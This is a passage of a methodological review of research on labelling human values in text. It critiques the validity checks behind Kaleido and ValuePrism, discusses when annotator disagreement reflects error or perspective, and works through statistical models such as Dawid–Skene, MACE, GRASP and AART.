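Sorensen and colleagues also compared how often groups among the 613 participants agreed with the claims or reported a missing perspective. They ran 32 tests across eight characteristics, including age, race, religion and politics. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely to (p = 0.029). These were the only two results with p-values below 0.05. We would expect one or two such results by chance in 32 tests, and neither was significant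 after correcting for the number of tests.

The study found no clear difference between groups in their average answers, but this doesn't show that there is none. Some groups were also far too small to support conclusions about the people they stood for. The published breakdown by religion includes three Hindus and two Muslims, and two people's answers can't show that GPT-4's values represent Muslims. Everyone in the study lived in the United States.

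To show that two groups are alike, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say five percentage points, and check whether the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely inside that margin. Liberals agreed with 82.6% of the claims and conservatives with 80.0%. Using the published standard errors, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −9 to +14 points, which extends beyond the five-point margin, so the result fails the test. Those standard errors look too large, however. They match what we would get if each participant had answered one question, but each answered about 50. A proper analysis would probably give a narrower interval, and the result might then pass.

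Even a convincing match between averages could hide disagreement about particular values. Eight of nine conservatives but only four of 16 liberals agreed with an objection to giving people things for free that was based on personal responsibility. In the case of sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but only seven of 17 conservatives accepted a duty to protect life. These gaps run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in an average. The two claims are among the most divided of the 683, so chance probably exaggerates the gaps, but a study of whose values a dataset represents should examine such claims individually.

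### The weak correlation with human relevance judgments

Kaleido scores how relevant each value is to a situation. It learned to do this by distinguishing values that GPT-4 had written for a situation from values GPT-4 had written for other situations. To compare the scores with human judgment, Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 judgments on each of about 700 items and correlated the scores with the share of people who called each item relevant. They did this for five model sizes.

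| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy at recognizing GPT-4's values | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 66.0% | 0.28 |
| 220 million | 83.5% | 0.30 |
| 770 million | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| 3 billion | 88.4% | 0.30 |
| 11 billion | 89.1% | 0.25 |

The correlations are positive and very unlikely to be due to chance, so the score carries some information about what people find relevant. A correlation of 0.30 means the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in their judgments.

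Noise in the human judgments partly explains why the correlations are weak. The kappa for these judgments was only 0.073. As a rough approximation, we can treat that as the reliability of a single answer. The average of 18 answers then has a reliability of about 0.59, which limits the correlation to about 0.77. Correcting for this raises the correlations from 0.25–0.31 to about 0.33–0.40, which is still weak.

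Restricted range could matter more. A correlation shrinks when the items hardly differ from one another, just as height would predict little about success among professional basketball players. The items came from 100 situations at about seven per situation, the average number that GPT-4 wrote, so they were apparently all values that GPT-4 had already thought relevant. The published agreement figures imply that about 94% of the human answers were "relevant". The standard correction is

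$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

where $u$ is how many times more spread out the model's scores would be across a full range of items. If $r$ is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.43 when $u$ is 1.5 and 0.69 when $u$ is 3. We don't know $u$, so restricted range could explain some of the weakness or most of it. Adding plainly irrelevant values to the test would settle the matter.

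Whether to test the score on the full range of candidates or only on plausible ones depends on how it is used. Kaleido first uses it to discard poor candidates from a long list, so the full range is the right test for that step. But Kaleido also uses the score to weight the remaining values when it adds them up into a verdict. Those values all look plausible, so the narrow range is the realistic test, and there the score follows human judgment only loosely.

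The table also shows that accuracy at recognizing GPT-4's values rose by 23 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the correlation with people didn't rise. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest model's scores are overconfident. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at agreement with GPT-4 would have seen steady progress, even though the models weren't getting closer to matching people.

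### Comparisons with GPT-4 and other datasets

Crowdworkers also compared Kaleido's lists of values with GPT-4's for 200 situations. They preferred the 3-billion-parameter version's lists 55.5% of the time, and judged them more complete 65.1% of the time and more accurate 58.9% of the time. When the researchers switched off the filter that removes irrelevant values, the lists grew from about eight items to 11, and the share judged more accurate rose to 64.3%. Either the filter had been removing good values, or crowdworkers judged lists to be more accurate because they were longer. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a version that gave five items was judged more accurate only 32.4% of the time. Two crowdworkers agreed fairly often about completeness (kappa 0.39), which they could partly judge by length, but their agreement about accuracy was barely above chance (kappa 0.05).

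In other checks, crowdworkers judged each value separately. They accepted 92.6% of the 11-billion-parameter model's labels for whether a value supports or opposes an act, and 94.8% of its explanations. The rates for GPT-4, whose outputs the model was trained on, were 93.1% and 94.7%. These similar rates are evidence that the model learned to copy GPT-4, but they support the validity of its labels only to the extent that GPT-4's labels were valid.

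Tests on datasets that GPT-4 didn't write are more independent. On ETHICS, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, Kaleido averaged 43.7% across five tasks, compared with 40.6% for ChatGPT and 24.2% for random guessing. When the system combined its values into verdicts on whether acts were acceptable, it beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer by at least 25 points on two datasets, but by less than two points on two others. So the values carry some information about people's moral verdicts, but they could still be the wrong values, because a model can correctly condemn an act for the wrong reason.

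### Human rights coverage and false balance

To check ValuePrism's coverage against an outside list, Sorensen and colleagues extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each one, they used a language model to find the 20 closest rights in ValuePrism, then decided by hand whether any matched. They found a match for all but one.

Cronbach and Meehl would call this content validity, meaning evidence that a test's items sample the subject it is supposed to cover. The result is useful evidence that ValuePrism doesn't ignore whole areas of human rights. Still, the dataset contains about 4,600 distinct rights, so some match was likely for most of the 41, and a few matches are loose. A clause about the lawful limits on people's freedoms is matched to "Legal autonomy". Counting the clause that protects privacy, family, home and reputation as the one miss may be too harsh,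 because ValuePrism does include a "Right to privacy". More importantly, the check shows only that a right appears somewhere in the dataset, not that GPT-4 mentioned it in the situations where it mattered. The check also doesn't cover values or duties.

A system built to show several sides may also produce one where none exists. Sorensen and colleagues call this false balance, by analogy with news reports that give a baseless view equal time. They wrote ten plainly bad situations and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido produced no values supporting the bad ones or opposing the good ones. They rightly call this limited evidence, and with no failures in 20 attempts, the true failure rate on similar situations could still be as high as 14%.

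The situations were also easy, because most of the wording made the verdict obvious. "Lying to someone just to hurt them" and "Killing someone without cause" rule out the reasons a person might offer in defence. Odd cases without such wording are harder. Sorensen and colleagues print ten randomly chosen outputs. One is for high-fiving someone because their dog has died, and Kaleido lists compassion and gratitude as values that support doing it.

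## When disagreement is error and when it is a perspective

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among annotators can be informative, so researchers should keep it in the data. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that model evaluations should take disagreement into account. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, associate a wider "perspectivist turn" with a 2023 paper by Federico Cabitza and colleagues. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, writes that people may label the same text differently because they genuinely disagree, the question is subjective, or more than one answer is plausible. Plank argues that ignoring this variation causes problems at every later step, including training and evaluation.

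Under the weak form of perspectivism, researchers need only publish every annotator's labels. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) did this for a set of hate-speech labels in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. Even someone who thinks each text has one right label can use such data, for example to look for careless annotators. Under the strong form, developers should use the individual labels to train and score models, so a model is right about a person if it predicts what that person would say. This is riskier because, if annotators differ through carelessness, developers will be rewarding a model for imitating it.

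### Five sources of disagreement

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of annotation problems, which call for different remedies. The examples below apply these distinctions to value labels.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
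| Error: the annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator tags every post containing "team" as loyalty | Retrain the annotator, give feedback or remove the labels |
| Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the answer | The guide doesn't say whether learning a language counts as stimulation | Clarify the guide or the list of labels |
| Impossibility: the text doesn't settle the answer | "Real patriots, these guys" appears without the news story it refers to | Add the story or drop the comment |
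| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs | One reader sees caring in the football player's thanks to his teacher, and another sees achievement | Clarify the guide or the list of labels |
| Identity: the annotator isn't the kind of person the study needs | In a study of how people read posts, a crowdworker pastes in a chatbot's answers | Remove the labels |

Misjudging why annotators disagree can be unfair to them as well as useless. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when unclear instructions or inadequate texts were the more likely cause. They suggest adding a "cannot be annotated" option, which helps to distinguish items that can't be annotated from ambiguous instructions.

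A perspectivist would object to their remedy for subjectivity. Under a stricter guide, everyone might have to label the football player's post as caring, but the readers who saw achievement in it would still see it. The stricter guide makes sense for studying what the player meant to express, but less sense for studying what readers take from the post.

Disagreement caused by an ambiguous task is easy to mistake for a difference in perspective. Epstein and colleagues describe a post warning that a solar storm would reach Earth that night. One rater praised it as a "great post to give others information", which the researchers read as care or universal concern. Another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, which the researchers read as humility and appreciation of nature. They present this as a difference in perspective, but the first rater was judging the decision to share the news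 and the second was judging the event itself. A guide that said which to label might have removed the disagreement. If the raters still differed under that guide, a difference in perspective would be the better explanation.

### How 1,079 people rated 19 values

Epstein and colleagues tried to predict individual ratings of posts on X, which makes their study a good test of strong perspectivism. They first trained participants on four invented posts, and participants had to choose the right answers to continue. Participants then rated four more posts that clearly did or didn't express a particular value, and had to get at least two right. This threshold was lenient, since someone who guessed would pass about 69% of the time if each answer had an even chance of being right. Some of the later disagreement could therefore come from people who hadn't understood the values.

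Each person rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on the 19 Schwartz values. A median of six people rated each of the 5,211 posts. To compare two people who rated the same post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between their 19 ratings. The correlation is 1 if both people put the values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
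| A person and GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| Two people | 0.201 |
| A person and the consensus of the other raters | 0.260 |
| A person and GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| A person and a personalized model | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that this metric is very conservative and that readers should use the figures only for comparison. Suppose one rater gives caring a 1 and every other value a 0, while another does the same for dependability. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly negative. If both give every value a 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers have to leave the pair out.

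The personalized model learns about each person from their answers to 25 calibration questions, each about how strongly one post reflects one value. To choose the questions, the team had 51 other people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. They subtracted the average rating for each combination so that only the disagreement remained. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, and took the most extreme combination from each of the 25 largest patterns. One question asks how strongly "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty, and another asks the same about hedonism.

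These 25 patterns account for 86% of the variation in disagreement. However, ratings from 51 people can produce at most 50 such patterns, so the largest 25 would account for more than half of the variation even if everyone had answered at random.

People agree with the personalized model more than with each other, but this could happen even if all disagreement were noise. Suppose everyone sees the same values in a post and their answers differ only through random error. A comparison between two people then includes both people's errors, while a comparison between a person and a model that has learned the shared reading includes only that person's. If two people correlate at 0.201, such a model could correlate with each of them at roughly √0.201 ≈ 0.45, well above the personalized model's 0.334.

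The rise from 0.294 to 0.334 is better evidence that people have their own perspectives, because it came after the model received information about individuals. But it is less than a third of the rise from 0.165 to 0.294, which came from learning what people have in common. Part of the smaller rise may also come from extra training data, since the personalized model trained on ratings of 3,000 posts and the fine-tuning used only 600. Predictions changed most for humility, although none of the calibration questions is about it. Either people's answers about other values help predict how they read humility, or much of the change was a general correction. The researchers could test this by swapping calibration answers between people and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

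People's own values also helped predict their ratings, but for only eight of the 19 values. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, so most of the eight are probably real. However, individuals differed most from the consensus on caring, humility and dependability, none of which is among the eight. The study therefore found no sign that people disagree about caring because some value it more than others.

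### Which texts divide annotators

Falk and Lapesa looked for text features associated with annotator disagreement in the Twitter and Reddit moral foundations corpora and in about 9,000 arguments labelled with human values. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when annotators split evenly. The features they measured explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement for tweets, nearly 10% for Reddit comments and only 3% for the arguments.

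Text complexity explained the most variation in disagreement in all three datasets. Texts with more sentences, for example, tended to produce more disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand complicated texts more often, or such texts may contain more values to notice. Irony raised disagreement in both moral foundations corpora, and storytelling lowered it, perhaps because stories make their moral explicit. But irony, sarcasm and storytelling together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in each dataset. The true figure for irony could be higher, because Falk and Lapesa used automatic classifiers to find it, which can miss it.

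Names of people and places were associated with more disagreement on Reddit but less on Twitter. Falk and Lapesa suggest that a name often makes clear what a short tweet is about. The datasets contained no information about the annotators, so the analysis can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from their backgrounds and how much from noise.

Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict which arguments would divide four annotators. One argument defends a multi-party system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. Models that predicted each annotator's labels and then compared them did poorly, with average F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that predicted disagreement directly scored between 0.65 and 0.80,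 while random guessing scored 0.51. Developers who want to flag divisive texts may therefore not need to model each annotator.

Homayounirad and colleagues call an argument subjective if even one annotator's labels differ from the others'. This definition is too broad. If all four annotators agreed on the right answer for a value but each independently made mistakes 5% of the time, about 19% of the arguments would still count as subjective for that value. A model couldn't predict random mistakes, so a model's success at predicting disagreement suggests that something in the text causes it. The cause could be a real choice between values or confusing wording.

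### Whether people repeat their own answers

One objection to perspectivism is that it makes every label unfalsifiable. If an annotator tags a weather report with "loyalty", a perspectivist can apparently say that the annotator sees it that way, and no evidence could show otherwise.

Perspectivists can reply that disagreement can be tested by having annotators label the same post twice, because people who really read it as loyalty should usually do so again once they have forgotten their first answer. Researchers rarely carry out this test. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that, of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

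They also had 16 crowdworkers label texts twice, two weeks apart, for offensive language, sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a word refers to something. The crowdworkers matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found a similar gap for hate speech, where 22 people matched themselves 74.5% of the time and each other 64.2%.

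People matched their own labels more often than they matched each other's. This is evidence of stable personal differences, because the two rates would have been the same if the texts had simply made everyone hesitate in the same way, although people may also have remembered some of their answers. But the first study's crowdworkers contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, so a single label is a poor record of someone's perspective. That study used texts that had already divided annotators, and people would probably be more consistent on ordinary texts. In the hate-speech study, the majority vote stayed the same 88.4% of the time, which is a good reason to keep publishing an aggregate label beside the individual ones.

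Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed diagnosing disagreement by checking whether annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, the text probably invites different perspectives. If they agree with neither, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. Only 14.5% of the texts fell into the first group, compared with 36.5% in the second. The proposal is sensible, but this experiment failed to validate it. When two researchers classified the texts by reading them, their classifications had no clear relation to the agreement figures, and the two often disagreed with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task).

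More recent studies give mixed results. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were in meaning. They agreed little with each other (alpha = 0.329), but when they repeated a rating, they gave the same score in 19 of 24 cases and were never more than one point away. Perspectivism predicts this pattern, although 24 repeats is very few. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two annotators score 250 texts a second time after low agreement in the first round. Each annotator's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.678) than with their own first scores, so the initial disagreement did not come from lasting differences in perspective.

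Annotators who change their answers aren't always being careless. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for techniques of social influence before and after a long period of annotation. Each person's two sets agreed only modestly (average alpha 0.442), but some of the change may have come from learning the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) followed one expert who labelled the parts of three Sumerian myths three times over several months. Although the expert had designed the labels, agreement between the readings was low (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert used much the same sequence of labels each time but often started a label one step earlier or later. This is one person's reading of very unusual texts, but it suggests that a considered interpretation can change.

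None of these tasks involved labelling values. Epstein and colleagues collected each person's ratings in a single session of about an hour, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement would have lasted. Suppose the same people rated the same posts again a month later. If each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.20 between different people, then about 20% of the variation would be shared, 40% would be stable but personal, and 40% would be noise. If the repeat correlation were also 0.20, there would be no sign of personal perspectives.

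### Three hard cases

Repeat labelling catches a careless annotator who answers at random, because the second set of answers won't match the first, but it misses one who always clicks "no value", because those answers will match perfectly. Attention checks and items with obvious answers are better for catching the second kind of annotator, and statistical models can estimate how often each annotator errs.

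Misread irony is harder to identify as an error because an annotator may well misread the same comment again a month later. For example, an annotator might know that "Real patriots, these guys" is about soldiers who sold secrets and still take it as sincere praise. Giving the same label twice therefore doesn't show that the label reflects a perspective. A better test is to explain the irony and ask again. If the annotator withdraws the label, it depended on a mistake about what the writer meant.

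The same test helps with disagreements that come from an unclear guide. Harvey and colleagues recommend repeat labelling to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity, but this may not be enough. Someone who assumes that learning a language counts as stimulation will probably assume it again next month, even if a clearer definition could change their answer.

Suppose a soldier posts, "The captain told us to hold the bridge, so we held it." Most annotators see obedience and choose authority, but one sees soldiers who wouldn't abandon their unit and chooses loyalty. That annotator gives the same answer a month later, knows everything the others know about the post, and can explain how it fits the guide's definition of loyalty. The loyalty label is a good candidate for a perspective, and a majority vote would discard it. If the annotator had instead said that any post about soldiers is about loyalty,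 the label would be an error, because under the guide annotators label what the post expresses, not what its subject usually brings to mind.

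## Statistical models that separate noise from group disagreement

A majority vote on the soldier's post would discard the loyalty label whether the annotator who chose it was careless or had a considered reading. Statistical models can do better by estimating each annotator's reliability from their whole record. But the best-known models assume that every post has one true label, so a minority with its own consistent reading looks like annotators who make many mistakes.

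### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published their model in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). The model treats each item's true label as hidden and gives each annotator an error table showing how often they choose each label when a given label is true. For a yes-or-no label, the table reduces to two numbers. Sensitivity ($\alpha_j$ for annotator $j$) is the share of truly positive items that the annotator marks as positive, and specificity ($\beta_j$) is the share of truly negative items that they mark as negative. The key assumption is that annotators' errors are independent given the true label.

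If we knew the true labels, we could count each annotator's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the likely true labels. We know neither, so the model alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at the probability $\mu_i$ that each post $i$ is positive, such as the share of annotators who said yes.
2. Treat those guesses as provisional truth and estimate the overall share of positives, $\pi$, as the average of the $\mu_i$. Then estimate each annotator's error rates, where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ said yes to post $i$ and 0 if they said no:

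$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i} \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}$$

3. Use the error rates to update the probability for each post:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\pi P_i}{\pi P_i + (1-\pi) N_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of the answers that post $i$ received if the post is truly positive, and $N_i$ is their probability if it is truly negative. Each is a product with one factor per annotator because of the independence assumption.

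4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes errors as guessing. On each item, annotator $j$ gives the true label with probability $\theta_j$, and otherwise picks a label at random from their own habitual mix, in which label $k$ has probability $\xi_{jk}$:

$$P(y_{ij} = k) = \theta_j\,[k = z_i] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

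The bracket is 1 if $k$ is the true label $z_i$ and 0 otherwise. The model works well for finding people who give the same answer to every item.

### What the model does with two groups

Suppose ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, judge whether each of 100 posts involves authority. All ten say yes to 30 posts and no to another 30. On the remaining 40, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no, perhaps because A counts any post about following an order, while B counts only posts that approve of obedience.

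The 40 contested posts start with a probability of 0.70, the share of annotators who said yes. The model then estimates a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 30/42, or 0.71, for A's annotators, and a sensitivity of 30/58, or 0.52, and a specificity of 1 for B's. Using these estimates in step 3 raises the contested posts' probability to 0.999 in a single round. The model soon settles on classifying 70 posts as positive. Each B annotator said yes to only 30 of those, which gives a sensitivity of 30/70, or about 0.43, while each A annotator gets a sensitivity and specificity of 1.

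This near-certainty comes from the independence assumption, under which A's votes count as seven separate pieces of evidence, although they are one reading that seven people share. The result also depends on whom the researchers recruited. With seven annotators from B and three from A, the model would treat B's labels as correct and give each A annotator a specificity of 0.43. MACE does no better on the original data, where it estimates that B's annotators knew the answer 43% of the time and otherwise automatically said no.

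A model with one answer key per group fits every annotator's labels without error. Authority applies to 70 posts under group A's key and 30 under group B's. But a perfect fit is weak evidence for the model by itself, because a model with a separate key for every annotator would fit any set of labels.

### Telling group B from three careless annotators

Suppose instead that A's key is right and B's annotators are careless, each missing 57% of the true positives at random. The Dawid–Skene model would estimate the same sensitivity for them as before, but other checks would give very different results.

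| Check | B shares a reading | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between two B annotators | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Of the 70 posts A marks, those on which all three B annotators agree | 70 | About 19 |
| Chance that a B annotator repeats their answer on one of those 70 | 100% | 51% |
| Clear positives found, out of 30 | 30 | About 13 |

The correlation between annotators is the most useful check when each person has labelled each post only once. If there is a single key, two annotators' labels resemble each other only because both resemble the key. Each B annotator correlates with A's key at 0.43, so under that assumption two of them should correlate at 0.43 × 0.43, or 0.18. A correlation of 1 means that they share something the single key leaves out.

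Group B's annotators could still all be making the same mistake. If someone had given them an outdated annotation guide, they would pass every check in the table. The researchers would have to explain the difference and ask them to label the posts again.

### Models with room for more than one reading

Multilevel models split the variation in labels among several sources. A simple version is

$$y_{ij} = m + u_i + v_{g} + w_j + t_{ig} + e_{ij}$$

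where $m$ is the overall average, $u_i$ belongs to the post, $v_g$ is group $g$'s general tendency to say yes, $w_j$ is the same tendency in annotator $j$, $t_{ig}$ is the group's particular reading of that post, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. Researchers usually put yes-or-no labels on a log-odds scale, but ordinary variances are easier to follow. If we give the two groups equal weight, the worked example splits like this:

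| Source of variation | B shares a reading | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 60% | 43% |
| Group's general tendency | 16% | 16% |
| Group's reading of particular posts | 24% | 7% |
| Left over | 0% | 34% |

Comparing only how often each group said yes would give the same 16% in both cases. The evidence for a shared reading comes from how the groups label particular posts. The leftover share combines momentary slips with each person's own stable readings, and only repeated labels from the same person on the same post can separate the two.

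Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, is for questions to which the researcher doesn't know the accepted answers. In a version with several answer keys, the probability that person $j$ says yes to item $i$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = D_j\, z_{i,c(j)} + (1-D_j)\, g_j$$

Here $c(j)$ is person $j$'s culture, $z_{i,c(j)}$ is that culture's answer (1 or 0), $D_j$ is the chance that the person knows it, and $g_j$ is their chance of guessing yes. With one answer key, the model is the same as MACE for yes-or-no labels. With several, it can infer which key each person uses from their answers, so it doesn't need demographic information.

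A common rule of thumb is to accept a single key if the largest factor in the correlations between people is at least three times the next largest. In the worked example the ratio is about 3.6, so the rule would accept a single key. B has a perfectly consistent key of its own, but as a minority of three in ten it is too small for the rule to detect.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also derives groups from the labels, by clustering annotators who agree with one another. Models trained on these clusters predicted subjective labels better than models of the majority vote or of individual annotators.

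Other researchers start from known groups. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

They call this ratio the group association index, and it is about 1 if group membership makes no difference. With Krippendorff's alpha and its cross-group equivalent, group B would score 1 / 0.31, or 3.2, if its annotators share a reading, but only 0.18 / 0.31, or 0.6, if they are careless. To test whether a score could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and count how often a random group scores at least as high.

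Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans had rated for safety. Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. White men scored 1.26, partly because they tended to call conversations safe, and Asian women scored 0.54. Only the White men's score remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the group had only nine members. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance (alpha 0.22), so even the group with the clearest result was far from sharing a single set of answers. The researchers suggest that a score below 1 means a group contains subgroups who agree more with outsiders. The careless version of group B would also score below 1, and they acknowledge that they can't yet separate disagreement worth keeping from poor annotation.

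### Networks with one output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a neural network to predict each annotator's label instead of the majority's. All annotators share one representation of the text, $h(x_i)$, but each has their own output layer. For a yes-or-no label, this amounts to

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(w_j \cdot h(x_i) + b_j\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b_j$ belong to annotator $j$.

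A single network predicted how each of 18 annotators would label social media posts for hate speech, using a dataset of 27,665 posts. The majority of its 18 predictions matched the annotators' majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a network trained directly on majority labels. Training a separate network for each annotator gave only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. Results for six emotions in Reddit comments were mixed, and the differences were mostly within the variation between runs.

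A network could learn group B's reading of the contested posts if their wording predicts it, but it could learn only the rate of yes answers from an annotator who answers at random. Predictability is therefore some evidence against random noise. It doesn't show that an annotator considered the posts carefully, because someone who tags every post containing "team" as loyalty is also very easy to predict.

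### Whether the noise audit removed noise

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, removed disputed labels instead of modelling them. They worked with the Twitter and Reddit moral foundations corpora and a corpus of news articles in which annotators had highlighted passages. They identified suspect texts by the entropy of their labels:

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

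where $p_l$ is label $l$'s share of all the labels that annotators gave the text. They identified suspect individual labels by a silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average distance in meaning between the text and other texts with the same label, and $b$ is the average distance to texts with the nearest different label. A negative score means the text is closer in meaning to texts with a different label than to those with its own.

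Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette scores improved classification on all three corpora. Removing high-entropy texts helped on Twitter, barely on Reddit and not on news. Removing the same share of data at random didn't help. Mokhberian and colleagues conclude that the remaining labels were better.

However, they filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test set lost its disputed texts too. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of clear texts and 50% of disputed ones, and a fifth of the texts are disputed. Its overall accuracy is 74%. Removing the disputed texts from the test set raises that to 80%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The comparison with random removal doesn't rule out this effect, because random removal leaves the mix of clear and disputed texts unchanged. A fairer test would filter only the training data.

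Entropy also doesn't distinguish disagreement among annotators from the presence of several values in a text. If all the annotators tag a tweet with both harm and cheating, they agree completely, but the two labels have equal shares, so the entropy is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if half the annotators chose only harm and the other half only cheating. Mokhberian and colleagues give three examples of high-entropy tweets, and by their own account two of them aren't simply noise. They describe one, about police beating Freddie Gray, as containing several dimensions of morality, and another, which welcomes the arrest of the officers, as subjective. The third, "no justice, no peace", is the only one for which they say that some of the labels have nothing to do with the text.

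The silhouette score can penalize a minority. In the worked example, the contested posts account for 280 of the 580 "yes" labels but only 120 of the 420 "no" labels. If the distance is 0.4 between two contested posts and 0.8 between a contested post and a clear one, contested posts are closer on average to the "yes" labels (0.61) than to the "no" labels (0.69). Group B's answers on the contested posts then score about −0.11 and group A's about +0.11, so the filter would remove B's labels first, although nobody made a mistake. Mokhberian and colleagues warn that filtering could remove the labels of particular groups and suggest removing labels from each group in balanced proportions.

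Asking people about the suspect labels would be more informative. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that did this for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained their labels for 500 sentence pairs, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. A label is probably a slip if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate reading if annotators who didn't choose it accept it.

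### Later work on modelling annotators

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, argue that disputed texts are hard to learn because models trained on majority labels can't use the disagreement, not because the texts are mislabelled. They looked at texts where a model trained this way gave the majority label a probability below 0.5. On these texts, a model of individual annotators was more confident about votes against the majority than about votes for it. This evidence is weaker than it seems because two of the three datasets had only two labels. A model that gives one label less than 0.5 must give the other more, so the pattern could appear even if the annotator model had learned nothing about individuals.

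Some of the audit team had already changed their approach in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023), which groups the audit with research that treats disagreement as noise. The new model, AART, learns a vector for each annotator and adds it to the text's vector before a shared output layer makes the prediction. The researchers averaged F1 over annotators so that those who gave few labels counted as much as those who gave many.

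| Task | Trained on majority labels | One output layer per annotator | AART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, three topics | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Offensive tweets, racial bias corpus | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Giving each annotator a separate output layer worked less well than ignoring individual annotators, because many had labelled too few texts to train their own layer. AART did best, though its lead on irony was within the variation between runs. On the three-topic tweets, the accuracy gap between annotators who often dissented and the rest was 0.07 for AART and 0.14 for the majority-trained model.

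AART's "annotator-aware representations" may capture less of an annotator's perspective than the name suggests. If the shared output layer is linear, as the description implies, each annotator's vector adds the same amount to the score for every text. In that case, the vector can represent how readily someone calls texts offensive, but it can't distinguish two people who do so equally readily but are offended by different things.

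Mokhberian and colleagues also added artificial annotators to the data, eight who always voted with the majority and eight who always voted against it. The model placed the two sets far apart, which shows that it detects consistent dissent, but also that it does so when the dissenters hold no view. They acknowledge that their work doesn't separate noise from natural disagreement.

### How much demographic groups explain

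In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether information about annotators' demographic groups improves predictions of their individual labels. They added layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a network with one output per annotator. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. The data covered 5,002 Americans who had rated online comments for toxicity. For women, F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. The differences were not statistically significant for any attribute.

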